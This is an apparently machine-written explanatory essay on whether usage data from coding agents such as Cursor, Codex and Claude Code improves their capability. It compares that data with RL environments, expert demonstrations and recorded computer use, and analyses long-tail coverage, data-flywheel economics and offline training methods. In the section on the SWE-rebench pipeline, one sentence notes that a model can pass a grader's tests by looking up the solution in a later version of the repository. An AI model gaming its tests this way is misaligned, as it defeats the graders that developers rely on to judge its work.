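# How much real usage data contributes to the capability of frontier AI agents

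## The question and the four sources of training data

An AI agent is a language model with tools. The software around the model, called its harness, lets it search files, run programs, read the results and try again until it finishes a task or stops. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex, and Anthropic sells one called Claude Code. When someone uses one of these products, the company can record what the person asked for, what the agent did and what the person did next. These records are called usage data. A trace is the record of one session, with every message, tool call and result in order.

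Companies and investors disagree about how much usage data improves agents. Some describe a data flywheel, in which people use the agent, the company trains on the records, and the improved agent attracts more people. Others think progress comes mostly from practice environments that companies build or buy, specialists they pay, and recordings of people working at computers. They disagree most about long tasks that an agent carries out alone, because most usage records so far come from fairly short exchanges.

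Agents can already do quite long tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR (2026) found in January that the length of task a leading model completes with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Its May 2026 chart shows Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

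### From text predictor to agent

Developers train an agent in stages, starting with pretraining. They adjust a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output), which start out random, until the network is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. EU law requires developers to publish summaries of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, presumably almost all of it for pretraining. This stage gives the model general knowledge, including a lot about code, but no practice at finishing a job.

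Many developers add a narrower second round of training, known as continued pretraining or midtraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an existing model, Kimi K2.5, further on mostly code. Agent traces can be included as early as this round. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a model named ROME was trained in this round on data that included about 300 billion tokens of traces, which stronger models produced in simulated workspaces with no customers involved.

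Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects worked examples, each pairing a request with a good way to carry it out, and trains the model to reproduce them. One good example of a task is enough to train on. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, report that this makes SFT practical where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get.

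In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task several times without a worked example. A grader (a test, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training step makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the weight on each attempt is its score minus the group's average score. If the model passes two of eight attempts, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For this reason, people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the current model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

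So RL, unlike SFT, needs a way to attempt the same task repeatedly from the same starting point and a score for each attempt. The four data sources differ a lot in whether they supply these.

### One failing test and four kinds of data

For example, a programmer at an online shop types "checkout test fails since yesterday, fix it" into her editor. A library update has changed how the shop rounds prices. The agent runs the test, reads the error, searches for the rounding function, edits it, runs the test again and reports success.

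**Usage data** is the record of that session and what happens afterwards. She keeps the edit, changes one line by hand, and an hour later writes "now the refunds are wrong". GitHub says it may collect similar data from individual subscribers to Copilot, its assistant for code editors, including outputs the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, repository structure and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Such a record is useful because the request and the complaint are real. But nobody wrote down the right answer, so the company must infer from her behaviour whether the fix was good.

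A developer can use records of real usage at any stage of training. It can add the text to midtraining, select successful sessions as SFT examples, or turn users' reactions into RL scores. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor does the last of these. There is plenty of material. Anthropic used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people for a single study.

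**An RL environment** for the same bug is a container, a sealed copy of an operating system, that holds the shop's code as it was before anyone fixed the test. The task is the instruction to make the test pass, and the grader runs the tests. The container can be reset, so the model can make its 64 attempts. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the public collection SWE-rebench produces such tasks in bulk. Its pipeline starts from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub and keeps those that programmers merged, that describe the problem well enough and that add or change tests. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the human fix, every failing test passes after it, and everything that worked before still works. That leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the initial pull requests.

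This pipeline involves no agent users, which supports the sceptics. Its weakness is the grader, because a model can pass the test by looking up the solution in a later version of the repository. This is one of the cheats that Barber and Denain's interviewees worry about most.

**Expert demonstrations** come from specialists whom the developer pays to produce them. Here an experienced engineer would work through the bug, explain why the rounding changed, fix the cause and check the refund code. Such a solution is best suited to SFT. The same people also contribute to RL, because a test catches only some mistakes. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better design trade-offs. An expert can write those distinctions into a rubric, a list of criteria for a grader to apply. Brendan Foody, head of the data supplier Mercor, says in Sequoia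 Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that demand has moved since 2024 from crowds of low-paid annotators to teams of lawyers, doctors and engineers who build tasks and grading criteria. OpenAI also lists data that it made with "experienced professionals" among the sources for GPT-6 Astra.

**Recorded computer use** would show an engineer fixing the bug with or without an agent. It captures her screen, clicks and keystrokes as she moves from the editor to the error logs, reads the library's release notes, and asks a colleague whether refunds use the same function. Little of that reaches the repository. Oderinwale, in *Automation's appetite for human traces*, calls this procedural data and gives the example of a program that collects apartment listings and suddenly returns nothing, without an error message. An experienced engineer guesses that the site has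 cut the program off for sending too many requests, while a model trained only on code may try one pointless repair after another. Recordings show what a person did but not why, so a developer has to reconstruct the intent or turn the recording into a task with a grader.

These sources overlap, which complicates crediting a gain to any one of them. Barber and Denain note that Cursor can use its users' data to build training tasks. If Cursor copies the checkout bug from a customer's session into a resettable container, the gain from training on it comes partly from usage data, which supplied the idea for the task, and partly from the engineering that made the task repeatable. Traces from environments are also used as examples in midtraining.

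The largest developers draw on most of these sources. OpenAI says that it may use interactions from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and that it also used synthetic data. It says it did not train GPT-6 Astra on interactions with that same model, probably because the model had no customers before its release. Anthropic lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, along with its own employees' use of internal models. Neither company gives the amount of usage data or the stage of training at which it is used. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of these summaries by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gives both documents a D+ for usefulness. The summaries show that developers may train frontier models on usage data, but not whether that data matters much.

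### Capability and fit to users

A "better agent" may be more capable or may fit its users better. Capability is the ability to finish harder and longer tasks. Fit to users covers tone, speed, coding style and how often people accept a suggestion. An agent could fit its users much better without becoming more capable, for instance by writing shorter replies and fewer code comments.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor trains for model intelligence and the developer's experience separately. Intelligence is the primary goal of RL, and auxiliary rewards cover the developer's experience. These rewards address coding style and communication, and they penalise irritating habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. Another penalty grows with the length of the agent's work, steeply at first and then more gradually, so that the agent handles easy requests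 quickly but can still work longer on hard ones.

The distinction matters because most of the gains that companies attribute to usage data are closer to fit than to capability. GitHub cites higher acceptance rates. Cursor's live trial measured whether edits stayed in the code, how often users sent annoyed follow-ups, and speed. An edit that stays in the code isn't necessarily correct, because a busy programmer may keep one that is merely tolerable.

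Still, fit and capability are not perfectly separate. CursorBench, Cursor's internal test suite, consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. Its median request is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, yet its median task requires changing 181 lines, against 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. An agent that misreads a short request at the start of a long job will do hours of competent work on the wrong thing. Guessing what people mean, which is a matter of fit on a one-line edit, therefore becomes a matter of capability on a day-long task. Real requests look like unusually good training material for this skill. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it.

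### Three claims that people run together

The most modest claim is that usage data raises capability at all. GitHub made a much stronger one when it announced that it would train on individual Copilot users' data from April 2026 unless they opted out, writing that "the future of AI-assisted development depends on real-world interaction data". Its evidence was that models improved after it added data from Microsoft employees, "including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". Higher acceptance rates are decent evidence that the models fit users better, but weak evidence that they became more capable. GitHub also had an interest in making the claim, because it wanted customers to stay opted in.

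A stronger claim is that spending on usage data raises capability more than spending the same money on other data. This claim is about marginal value, the gain from adding a given amount of usage data while everything else, including computing power, stays fixed. Kourabi and Patel lean toward this claim, crediting carefully selected user data with letting Cursor and a rival, Windsurf, train competitive models without the resources of a large laboratory. But Cursor's Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, already a strong model, and then went through large-scale RL in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues, who work at Cursor and use its logs daily, describe simulated environments as the primary way to train such models and add that "this has worked very well".

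Foody argues for spending on experts. "Only humans can measure the frontier in most domains", he says, because a model marks its own slide decks and legal memos unreliably. In his example, 1,800 expert-built tasks and about $500,000 of computing took the model GLM 4.7 from 4.7% to 26.6% on corporate law tasks. Mercor sells such tasks. The example doesn't compare them with usage data, so it shows only that expert work can produce large gains. Users are human too, and a lawyer who throws out an agent's memo has graded it, though the log may show only a deleted file. Much of the dispute is about how much of this judgement the logs capture.

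The boldest claim is that the gains compound and shut rivals out. *Own the Data Loop*, from the investors' newsletter Aspiring for Intelligence, argues that the lasting advantage is "the data you compound on top of both" the model and the harness, rather than either of them. Oderinwale also expects the companies with the largest networks to have the strongest "data moats", partly because a tool that knows a person's habits is a nuisance to leave. That would keep customers even if the agent never became more capable.

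From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* takes the opposite view, based on the record so far. Specialised data gave ChatGPT its friendly manner and the search product Perplexity its ability to work with the web, but nearly every major laboratory soon had both. This is a fair argument against the idea that any special data creates a monopoly. It is weaker when applied to usage data for long tasks, because a friendly manner is easy to see and imitate from outside, while skill at unusual and difficult work may not be.

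Usage data could pass the modest test and fail the other two. It could also be the best use of additional spending without excluding competitors, if its value levels off after the first million sessions or if rivals can get a similar effect by training on a leader's outputs. For the loop to exclude competitors, the leader's additional records must keep improving its model in ways that others cannot buy, build or copy, and customers must notice the difference and switch. Such records are most likely to be of rare failures, which a company sees in large numbers only when a great many people use its agent.

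## Rare cases and compounding gains: the case for usage data

The best argument for usage data is that it covers rare requests. A few kinds of request make up much of what people ask an agent to do, and a very large number of other kinds each turn up rarely. A company that builds RL environments can think of the common kinds, such as fixing a failing test or renaming a function. It can't list the rare ones in advance, because nobody there knows, for example, that one online shop's refund code follows a rounding rule an accountant asked for in 2014. Users bring such cases to the agent unprompted, and the company pays almost nothing extra to record them.

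Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Echo*. They work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that runs a coding assistant called CodeBuddy. They expect basic models to become more alike, so that competition will depend on rare, "long-tail" requirements and private business logic that never reach the internet. In their view, learning from these cases drives the data flywheel. They also suggest that records of such cases could one day make pretraining on public text less central.

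How much this is worth depends on how often rare cases come up when taken together, and on how quickly extra logs exhaust them.

### How much remains unseen

While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate the chance of encountering something new. If N logged requests are sorted into kinds, and N1 of those kinds occur exactly once, the chance that the next request is of a kind not yet in the log is about N1/N. For example, if 300 kinds occur exactly once in 10,000 requests, the next request has roughly a 3% chance of being a new kind.

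To see why, imagine removing one request from the log at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its kind is missing from the rest of the log exactly when that kind occurred only once, and the chance of picking such a request is N1/N.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) shows that the estimate becomes accurate as the log grows if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare kinds keep a substantial combined share. The estimate fails for some distributions with thin tails, and *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator works for every distribution. This matters little here because the coverage argument already assumes a heavy tail. A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on what someone decides to count as a kind. If "fix a checkout test" and "fix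 a refund test" are different kinds, there will be more one-offs than if both are "fix a test". The estimate also treats requests as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but real users repeat themselves and ask about new software every month.

Suppose the frequency of the j-th most common kind of request is proportional to 1/j². Since the frequencies add up to 1, the most common kind makes up 61% of requests, the second 15% and the hundredth about 0.006%. A log of N requests will probably contain the kinds whose frequency is above 1/N, which are roughly the first 0.78√N kinds. The total frequency of all the kinds beyond the J-th is about 0.61/J, so the unseen share, meaning the share of requests whose kind is missing from the log, falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The exact calculation multiplies each kind's frequency by the chance that it is absent from all N requests and adds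 up the results, which gives about 0.69/√N. A log 100 times as long therefore cuts the unseen share tenfold.

| Logged requests | Unseen share, 1/j² | Chance that a 200-step task meets an unseen kind, 1/j² | Unseen share, 1/j^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 75% | 24% |
| 1 million | 0.069% | 13% | 11% |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 1.4% | 5% |

The third column gives the strongest form of the case for usage data on long tasks, and it assumes that each step is an independent draw from the same distribution. An unseen share of 0.69% looks negligible for a single question, but over 200 steps, three in four tasks would include at least one unseen case. For such tasks, most of the value of the extra logs would then come from the part of the curve that looks flat to a user with short requests.

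The second million requests would add about 570 new kinds to the roughly 1,380 in the first million. These new kinds account for only 0.02% of requests.

Real tails may be much heavier than 1/j². *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives an exponent of about 1.2 for code and documentation queries to language models, though that curve doesn't fit well with its other finding, that the top 10% of queries make up 45% of traffic. With an exponent of 1.2, the unseen share falls only as the sixth root of N, so collecting 100 times as many logs roughly halves it. Extra data would never stop being useful, which supports the flywheel, but no company could cover the tail by collecting logs. After 100 million requests, a 200-step task would still involve about ten kinds of case that the logs don't contain. Any agent that finishes such a task must handle unfamiliar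 cases in some other way.

### From seeing a rare case to solving it

Machine learning theory offers some support for collecting rare cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models data as a mixture of many small groups, some of which appear only once in the training set. In a long-tailed mixture, these groups together make up enough of the data that a learner ignoring them does substantially worse on new data, so memorising even a single example is useful.

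However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that the theory assumes these single examples are mostly right, because the learner can't tell an unusual example from a wrong one. Usage logs meet this condition poorly, since an odd-looking edit may reflect a genuine requirement, a hurried workaround or something the programmer pasted into the wrong file.

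Dong and colleagues ran into this problem. Their pipeline uses the code that a programmer finally leaves in place as the training target. It gives less weight to edits to which a language model assigns very low probability, since these often come from people pasting in large blocks, and it drops some extremely long completions. The developers justify the project by the value of the long tail, but they discard part of it for sensible reasons. Keeping the unusual edits would require an independent check that they were correct.

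Models can also fail to retain rare knowledge from their training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models lose or distort such knowledge during training and use. *RPDR* (2026), a study of answering questions about obscure subjects, cites evidence that even much larger models struggle to memorise facts that appear rarely, and that models confuse them with more popular facts. These results concern facts, and I expect results for procedures to differ somewhat, but they are a reason not to assume that a model can handle a case just because it appears in the usage log.

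The opposite objection is that an agent may solve cases that no log contains. For example, an agent that has never encountered a particular library can still read its release notes and learn that the rounding rule changed. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which studies facts that occur exactly once in training data, argues that whether a model can succeed beyond the observed data depends on whether the unseen part has structure it can learn. Without such structure, its guesses about the unseen part are hallucinations.

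This weakens the flywheel argument for rare cases. The library's new rounding rule follows from the code and the documentation, so a generally skilled agent can work it out without any logs. The accountant's rule from 2014 doesn't follow from anything, and a record of it helps only that one shop. The records that could give a company a general advantage are those of undocumented habits and quirks that many customers share, such as what people usually leave out of a request.

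Some evidence suggests that this middle group is sizeable, at least for short tasks. Dong and colleagues trained a model on the work of developers at Tencent Cloud and then gave it to outside users, who accepted 37.6% of its suggestions, compared with 25.0% for the earlier model. Much of what the model had learned therefore wasn't specific to Tencent. But this was code completion, where the model suggests the next few lines, and Dong and colleagues leave multi-step agents to future work.

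The same project suggests that a company may not need many logs. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 completion requests a day, or about 2.7 million altogether. The main training set had 50,000 samples, a number equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. Over five months, the team kept the set at that size but improved how it extracted, trimmed, filtered and mixed the samples. The acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the gain came from this better processing. More data did help in a separate offline test, where scores rose as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 Python samples, but even 200,000 is less than a tenth of the number of requests in a day.

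A small sample may also be enough to decide what environments to build. A log of 10,000 sessions will almost certainly contain any kind of problem that makes up one session in 1,000. If engineers notice that the agent often fails when a test depends on the time zone, they can build a hundred variations on that problem and train the agent on them. A company with a modest number of users can do this. The same log would miss a one-in-100,000 problem nine times out of ten, so a larger rival would keep an advantage on such rare problems. How much that advantage matters depends on how well training on the hundred variations carries over to problems for which neither company has built environments.

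### When gains compound

Suppose an agent's quality is proportional to its data raised to the power a, and its usage is proportional to its quality raised to the power b. With a = 0.05, doubling the data raises quality by 3.5%. With b = 2, an agent that is 1% better attracts about 2% more usage.

If the company improves the agent by 1% without using usage data, such as by spending more on computing power, usage rises by b%, and so does the supply of data, which raises quality by a further ab%. This brings in more users and another gain of (ab)²%, and so on. If ab is below 1, the rounds get smaller and the total is the initial gain times 1/(1 − ab). With a = 0.05 and b = 2, ab is 0.1 and the total gain is about 1.11%, so the feedback loop adds only a ninth to the initial gain. If ab is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink and a small lead keeps growing. With b = 2, that would require a to be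 at least 0.5, which means that doubling the data would raise quality by at least 41%.

The value of a depends on how quality is defined. In the 1/j² example, going from 1 million to 100 million logs raises the share of familiar requests from 99.93% to 99.99%, so a is practically zero by that measure. But the average number of steps before the agent meets a kind of request it hasn't seen rises from about 1,450 to 14,500. That number grows as the square root of the data, so a is 0.5, and with b = 2 the loop just sustains itself.

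This is probably the most favourable honest calculation for the flywheel, and it rests on strong assumptions. The agent has to solve every kind of case it has seen and fail on every kind it hasn't, and usage has to quadruple when the agent's reliable working length doubles. With the heavier 1/j^1.2 tail, a falls to about 0.17 and the multiplier to 1.5. If the agent can handle unfamiliar cases, a falls further.

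Longer tasks also change how much data each user supplies. Jackson and colleagues expect people to check on agents only every few hours, which makes feedback rarer but clearer, since users judge a finished result. The amount of computing agents use could therefore grow quickly while the number of results users judge grows slowly.

b tends to be large when customers switch easily between similar products, and it shrinks as a company gains market share. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), an economics preprint, uses a standard model of customer choice in which a 1% gain in capability raises the market share of one of four equal firms by about 1.9%. In the same model, leaving prices aside, a firm that already had 80% of the market would increase its share by only 0.5%. After that point, the loop depends mostly on growth in the whole market.

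The preprint builds a fuller version of the loop, in which data go out of date and rivals' progress makes a firm's model less valuable. It concludes that the industry is heading towards natural monopoly, but this depends on its value for a of about 0.85, which it gets by assigning 35% of the inputs to computing power and all the rest, including algorithms, to data. With that value, the loop's strength is about 1.6, against a stabilising force of 0.6, and one firm takes the market. With a = 0.05, the loop's strength would be about 0.09 and the market would stay divided. The stabilising force is also doubtful. It is the extra loss of value for firms behind the leader, and in the preprint's own simulations it drives those firms out instead of helping them catch up.

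### When the gains stay with one firm

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) uses a model of two firms that compete on price over many periods to study whether learning from customers shuts rivals out. Each product has a base value plus a value that grows with the number of past customers, up to a ceiling. A firm that wins customers in one period learns more and can win them more easily in the next, so its lead grows. But a firm that starts with less data can win from the beginning if it will eventually gain more from data, because it can afford to charge less while it learns.

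For example, suppose the leader's data are worth $100 a year to each customer and can't become more valuable. An entrant has no data but a better training method, and its learning will be worth $40 after one year, $80 after two and $120 from then on. If both firms value each year at 95% of the one before, the entrant's learning averages about $108 a year, so the entrant wins. At 90%, the average is about $98 and the leader keeps the market. If the value of the entrant's learning also stopped at $100, the entrant could still win at the 95% rate by starting with a product worth about $9 a year more. For AI agents, much of that starting value comes from the base model, which a company can get without any users.

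*Is knowledge power?*, a later article by Hagiu and Wright, says that a strong position requires customer data that is highly valuable, keeps its value, and is proprietary, hard to substitute and hard to copy. Usage data from agents meets some of these conditions reasonably well. Data on rare cases stays valuable for a long time, and when failures are serious, as in driver assistance, most of the economic value can come from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy. Large existing datasets may also be poor substitutes. The founder of x.ai, which made an agent for arranging meetings by email, said that Google's huge archives were no threat because they contained no record of how people reply to an agent.

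Agents do worse on the other conditions. Developers can buy environments and expert work as substitutes for usage data, and rivals may copy some of an agent's skill by training on its outputs. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, compares this with an ordinary network such as a marketplace, where a newcomer has to persuade buyers and sellers to move. Buying data is usually easier than acquiring users, and he considers unique customer data rare.

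The benefit of usage data also depends on whose agent improves. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improve the product for everyone, from learning within a user, where they improve it only for that customer. Only learning across users helps a firm win new customers, while learning within a user makes existing customers reluctant to leave. Hagiu gives the example of companies that use customised versions of ChatGPT, whose data don't flow into the general model. If the most valuable records of long tasks are in corporate accounts like these, they will make customers loyal without giving the firm a general lead in capability.

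The gains from usage data sometimes go to a company that doesn't make the model. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a firm that builds a product on someone else's model and learns from usage how to adapt it more cheaply. This ties the firm to its supplier even though the model never improves. If the firm can reuse its experience with another model, the supplier finds it harder to keep the firm's business. For instance, a coding company with good records of which edits its users reject may be able to use them to test any new model it considers buying.

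Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, is less reassuring about competition. Using Google's search monopoly as her example, she argues that market power comes increasingly from control over who can generate and use future data, and less from the size of existing datasets. An entrant with a better learning curve is no threat if it can't get into the software where people work. A company that owns the code editor or the office software could therefore keep its advantage even if each additional usage log improved its model very little.

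## Why a log cannot replace an environment that can be reset

How much another usage log improves a model depends on the training method. The agent that repaired the online shop's checkout test edited the rounding function, but it could have gone back to the older version of the library instead. The log contains the result of the edit but not of the alternative. The company can't go back and try the alternative, because the programmer has since changed the repository and the log includes only the files that the agent read. The company also has no reliable score, only the programmer's later behaviour.

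A fixed log lacks the outcomes of actions the agent didn't take, a starting point the agent can return to and, usually, a reliable score. A resettable environment provides all three. Several training methods are designed to work without them, but most have drawbacks that grow with the length of the task.

### A group of one

RL weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the average for a group of attempts at the same task. A logged session is a group of one, so its score equals the average and its weight is zero. The model learns nothing from it, however well or badly the agent did.

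Pooling sessions from different users provides a noisy comparison. Suppose half of all requests are easy, and the agent completes 90% of them, while half are hard, and it completes 10%. The overall average is 50%, so a routine success on an easy request gets a weight of +0.5, whereas it would get +0.1 in a large group of attempts at the same request. These distortions cancel out over enough sessions, because the agent's choices didn't make the request easy. But the squared weights average 0.25 instead of 0.09, so the company needs nearly three times as many sessions for roughly the same precision. It could also train a second model to predict how hard each request is, but that model would make errors too.

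### Reweighting old sessions

Most of a company's logs come from models it has already replaced. Importance weighting is the standard way to estimate from such logs how well a new model would do. A session counts for more if the new model would have been likelier to act as the old one did, and for less if it would have been less likely. For N sessions, the estimate is

V = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ).

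Here Rᵢ is the score of session i, aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is everything that came before it. The old model takes that action with probability μ and the new one with probability π. The probabilities of the computer's responses cancel out of the formula because they are the same whichever model sent the command, so the company doesn't need to know how the shop's software works.

The estimate is right on average as long as the old model had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old model had no chance of going back to the older library, reweighting its sessions cannot show how that would have turned out.

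The bigger practical problem is that the weights vary widely. They average 1, but each is a product of one ratio per step, so in long sessions nearly all of them are close to zero and a few are very large. A handful of sessions then determines the result. Dividing N by the average squared weight gives the effective number of sessions, which is roughly how many fresh sessions from the new model would give an equally precise estimate. If the squared ratio at each step averages m regardless of what happened earlier, the squared weight of a T-step session averages m to the power T.

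Suppose the old model chose evenly between two actions at every step. If the new model splits them 55% to 45%, m is 1.01. If it splits them about 66% to 34%, m is about 1.1. A million logged sessions are then worth this many fresh ones:

| Steps per session | m = 1.01 | m = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 905,000 | 386,000 |
| 100 | 370,000 | 73 |
| 500 | 6,900 | fewer than 1 |

When m is 1.1, ten-step sessions lose about 61% of their value, which is tolerable when logs are plentiful, but hundred-step sessions lose almost all of it. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate less variable but biases it.

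*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for a coding agent called KCoder. If two models' choices differ by at most 1% at each step, up to 63% of their 100-step sessions can differ. A company that makes small, frequent updates to its model can therefore get much more from last week's logs than from last year's.

The formula also needs the exact text the old model received, and ordinary logs often don't preserve it. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that the harness rewrites the conversation history as it goes. It also makes its own calls, for example to summarise a long session, and these look like the agent's work in the log. In one check, they compared the training update computed from the full response with one computed only from text the model had verifiably produced. The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of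 0.076, and the one from the full response was 2.78 times as large.

### Copying good sessions

A developer can avoid the weights by training the model to copy sessions that went well, as in SFT. Suppose the model picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations that the demonstrator also reached. Its first mistake may put it in a situation that no demonstration contains, and it may then keep making mistakes until the end. If it does, a task of T steps has about εT²/2 mistakes on average. With ε at 0.1%, a 10-step task has about 0.055 mistakes and a 100-step task has about 4.9, which is about 90 times as many for a task ten times as long.

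The general result, that the extra cost is at most T²ε, comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do show growth of this order and introduces a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The partly trained model acts, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the model and repeats the process. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

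With DAgger, the main part of the extra loss is uTε, where u is the most loss one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, the loss on the 100-step task is about 0.3 instead of 4.9, assuming the same error rate in the situations the model itself reaches. If a wrong action can't be corrected, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) similarly concludes that, in the worst case, methods that ask an expert for help can't improve on plain copying.

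This is a good theoretical argument for usage data, because programmers correct agents in situations the agents created, which specialists preparing demonstrations in advance may never reach. But DAgger assumes that the expert gives the right action at every step. A user's complaint such as "Now the refunds are wrong" arrives after the last step and doesn't identify which step caused the problem. The quadratic growth is also an upper bound. Coding agents rerun tests and often fix their own mistakes, so their errors need not accumulate that quickly.

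### Learning from scored logs

The goal of offline RL is to learn, from a fixed set of scored logs, a better way of acting than the one that produced them. Many of its methods estimate the value of each action in each situation, which is the score the agent could still expect after taking it. Such a method can combine the good first half of one failed session with the good second half of another.

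Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that no method can reliably learn to act well from a log alone, even under assumptions that sound generous. In their setting, the log gives reasonably good coverage of every situation that any agent could reach. The learner has two possible actions at each step and only two candidate functions for estimating value, and for any way of acting, one of the two functions is exactly right. Even so, every method falls far short of the best result on some problems unless the number of logged steps grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations. A software repository has practically countless possible situations.

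That proof uses logs containing some situations that no agent could reach. Foster and colleagues also prove a version for logs collected by actually acting in the environment. In that version, the data requirement grows with the number of situations, or else exponentially with either the task's effective length or how unevenly the log covers the task. These are worst cases, constructed to defeat the learner, and real software is more regular. But Foster and colleagues also point out that, under the conditions of the first proof, known methods succeed if the learner can return to the logged situations and try actions from there.

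Offline RL can beat copying the logged actions under conditions that Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) identify in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* It helps if each attempt earns a single score for success or failure, and if only a few steps are critical, so that the agent can easily recover from mistakes elsewhere. It also helps if the data are noisy but still cover the situations and actions that the best policy would involve. Given one score per attempt and such coverage, the bound on offline RL's error grows with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for copying grows in proportion to the length.

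On three simulated robot-arm tasks, copying expert demonstrations succeeded in 14.5% to 33.2% of attempts. Offline RL on the same amount of noisier data, which included failed attempts, succeeded in 85.7% to 92.4%. When both methods used expert data, offline RL often did no better than copying unless it was carefully tuned. The counterexample is a path along a cliff, where one wrong step at any point ends the attempt.

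Coding sessions probably have few critical steps, such as deleting a database, and many steps where a mistake does little harm, such as opening a file. Sessions by today's model also rarely contain what a much better agent would do. The robot experiments also had a simulator that could check whether each attempt had succeeded.

### Turning a session back into an environment

A developer can answer many of these objections by rebuilding the environment. For the checkout bug, the developer would need a grader and the repository and library versions from the time of the request. The grader could be a set of tests based on the code the programmer finally kept and on her complaint about refunds.

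One benchmark shows that environments can be rebuilt from logs on a small scale. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Together, a set of 109 repository tasks that its developers reconstructed from real sessions. A simulated user continues each conversation according to the original user's intentions. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, succeeds in 34.9% of runs. The tasks are used for testing, and the paper describes real interaction logs as "scarce, costly, and difficult to convert into verifiable training examples". Scarcity affects researchers more than a company like Cursor, but a company with plenty of logs still has to convert them.

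Even environments designed for training can be faulty. Li, Liu and colleagues checked 14,601 environments from a public collection of command-line tasks and classified 6.9% as invalid, mostly because they failed the test of their starting state.

Some kinds of training may not need tests. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, prompt a strong "teacher" model to improve a randomly chosen function in a repository. The teacher describes the change it made, then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. If enough lines of the two versions match, the second attempt becomes a training example. At the scales they tried, data checked this loosely was as useful as data checked with tests. About 8,000 examples from Django, a popular web framework, costing $1,300, were enough for a smaller model to match its teacher on that repository's tasks. Even twice as many examples from other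 repositories were not enough.

This used access to the code but no user logs. A company that may train on its customers' repositories could therefore get much of the benefit of specialisation without recording any sessions. Shen and colleagues caution that a student model rarely does much better than its teacher, so a developer whose model is already the strongest may have to rely on RL, which needs a grader.

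### Simulating the user

A copied repository doesn't include the programmer, who would have answered questions and objected to a bad fix. AutoInteract, a training method from *Aligning Autoresearch*, replaces the programmer with a user simulator based on SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents. At points in these conversations, a language model writes the user's next message, and a judge model compares it with what the real user wrote. The developers use these comparisons to improve the simulator's instructions. They also have a language model write a profile of each user's habits, such as being vague, objecting or changing their mind, and then write variations on these profiles.

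The simulated user then talks an agent through a programming task that already has a solution and tests. A conversation goes into the training set only if the model being trained solves the task in at most 40% of attempts and a stronger model solves it in at least 70%. During RL, the task's original tests score the final answer, so nobody has to infer success from the user's reactions.

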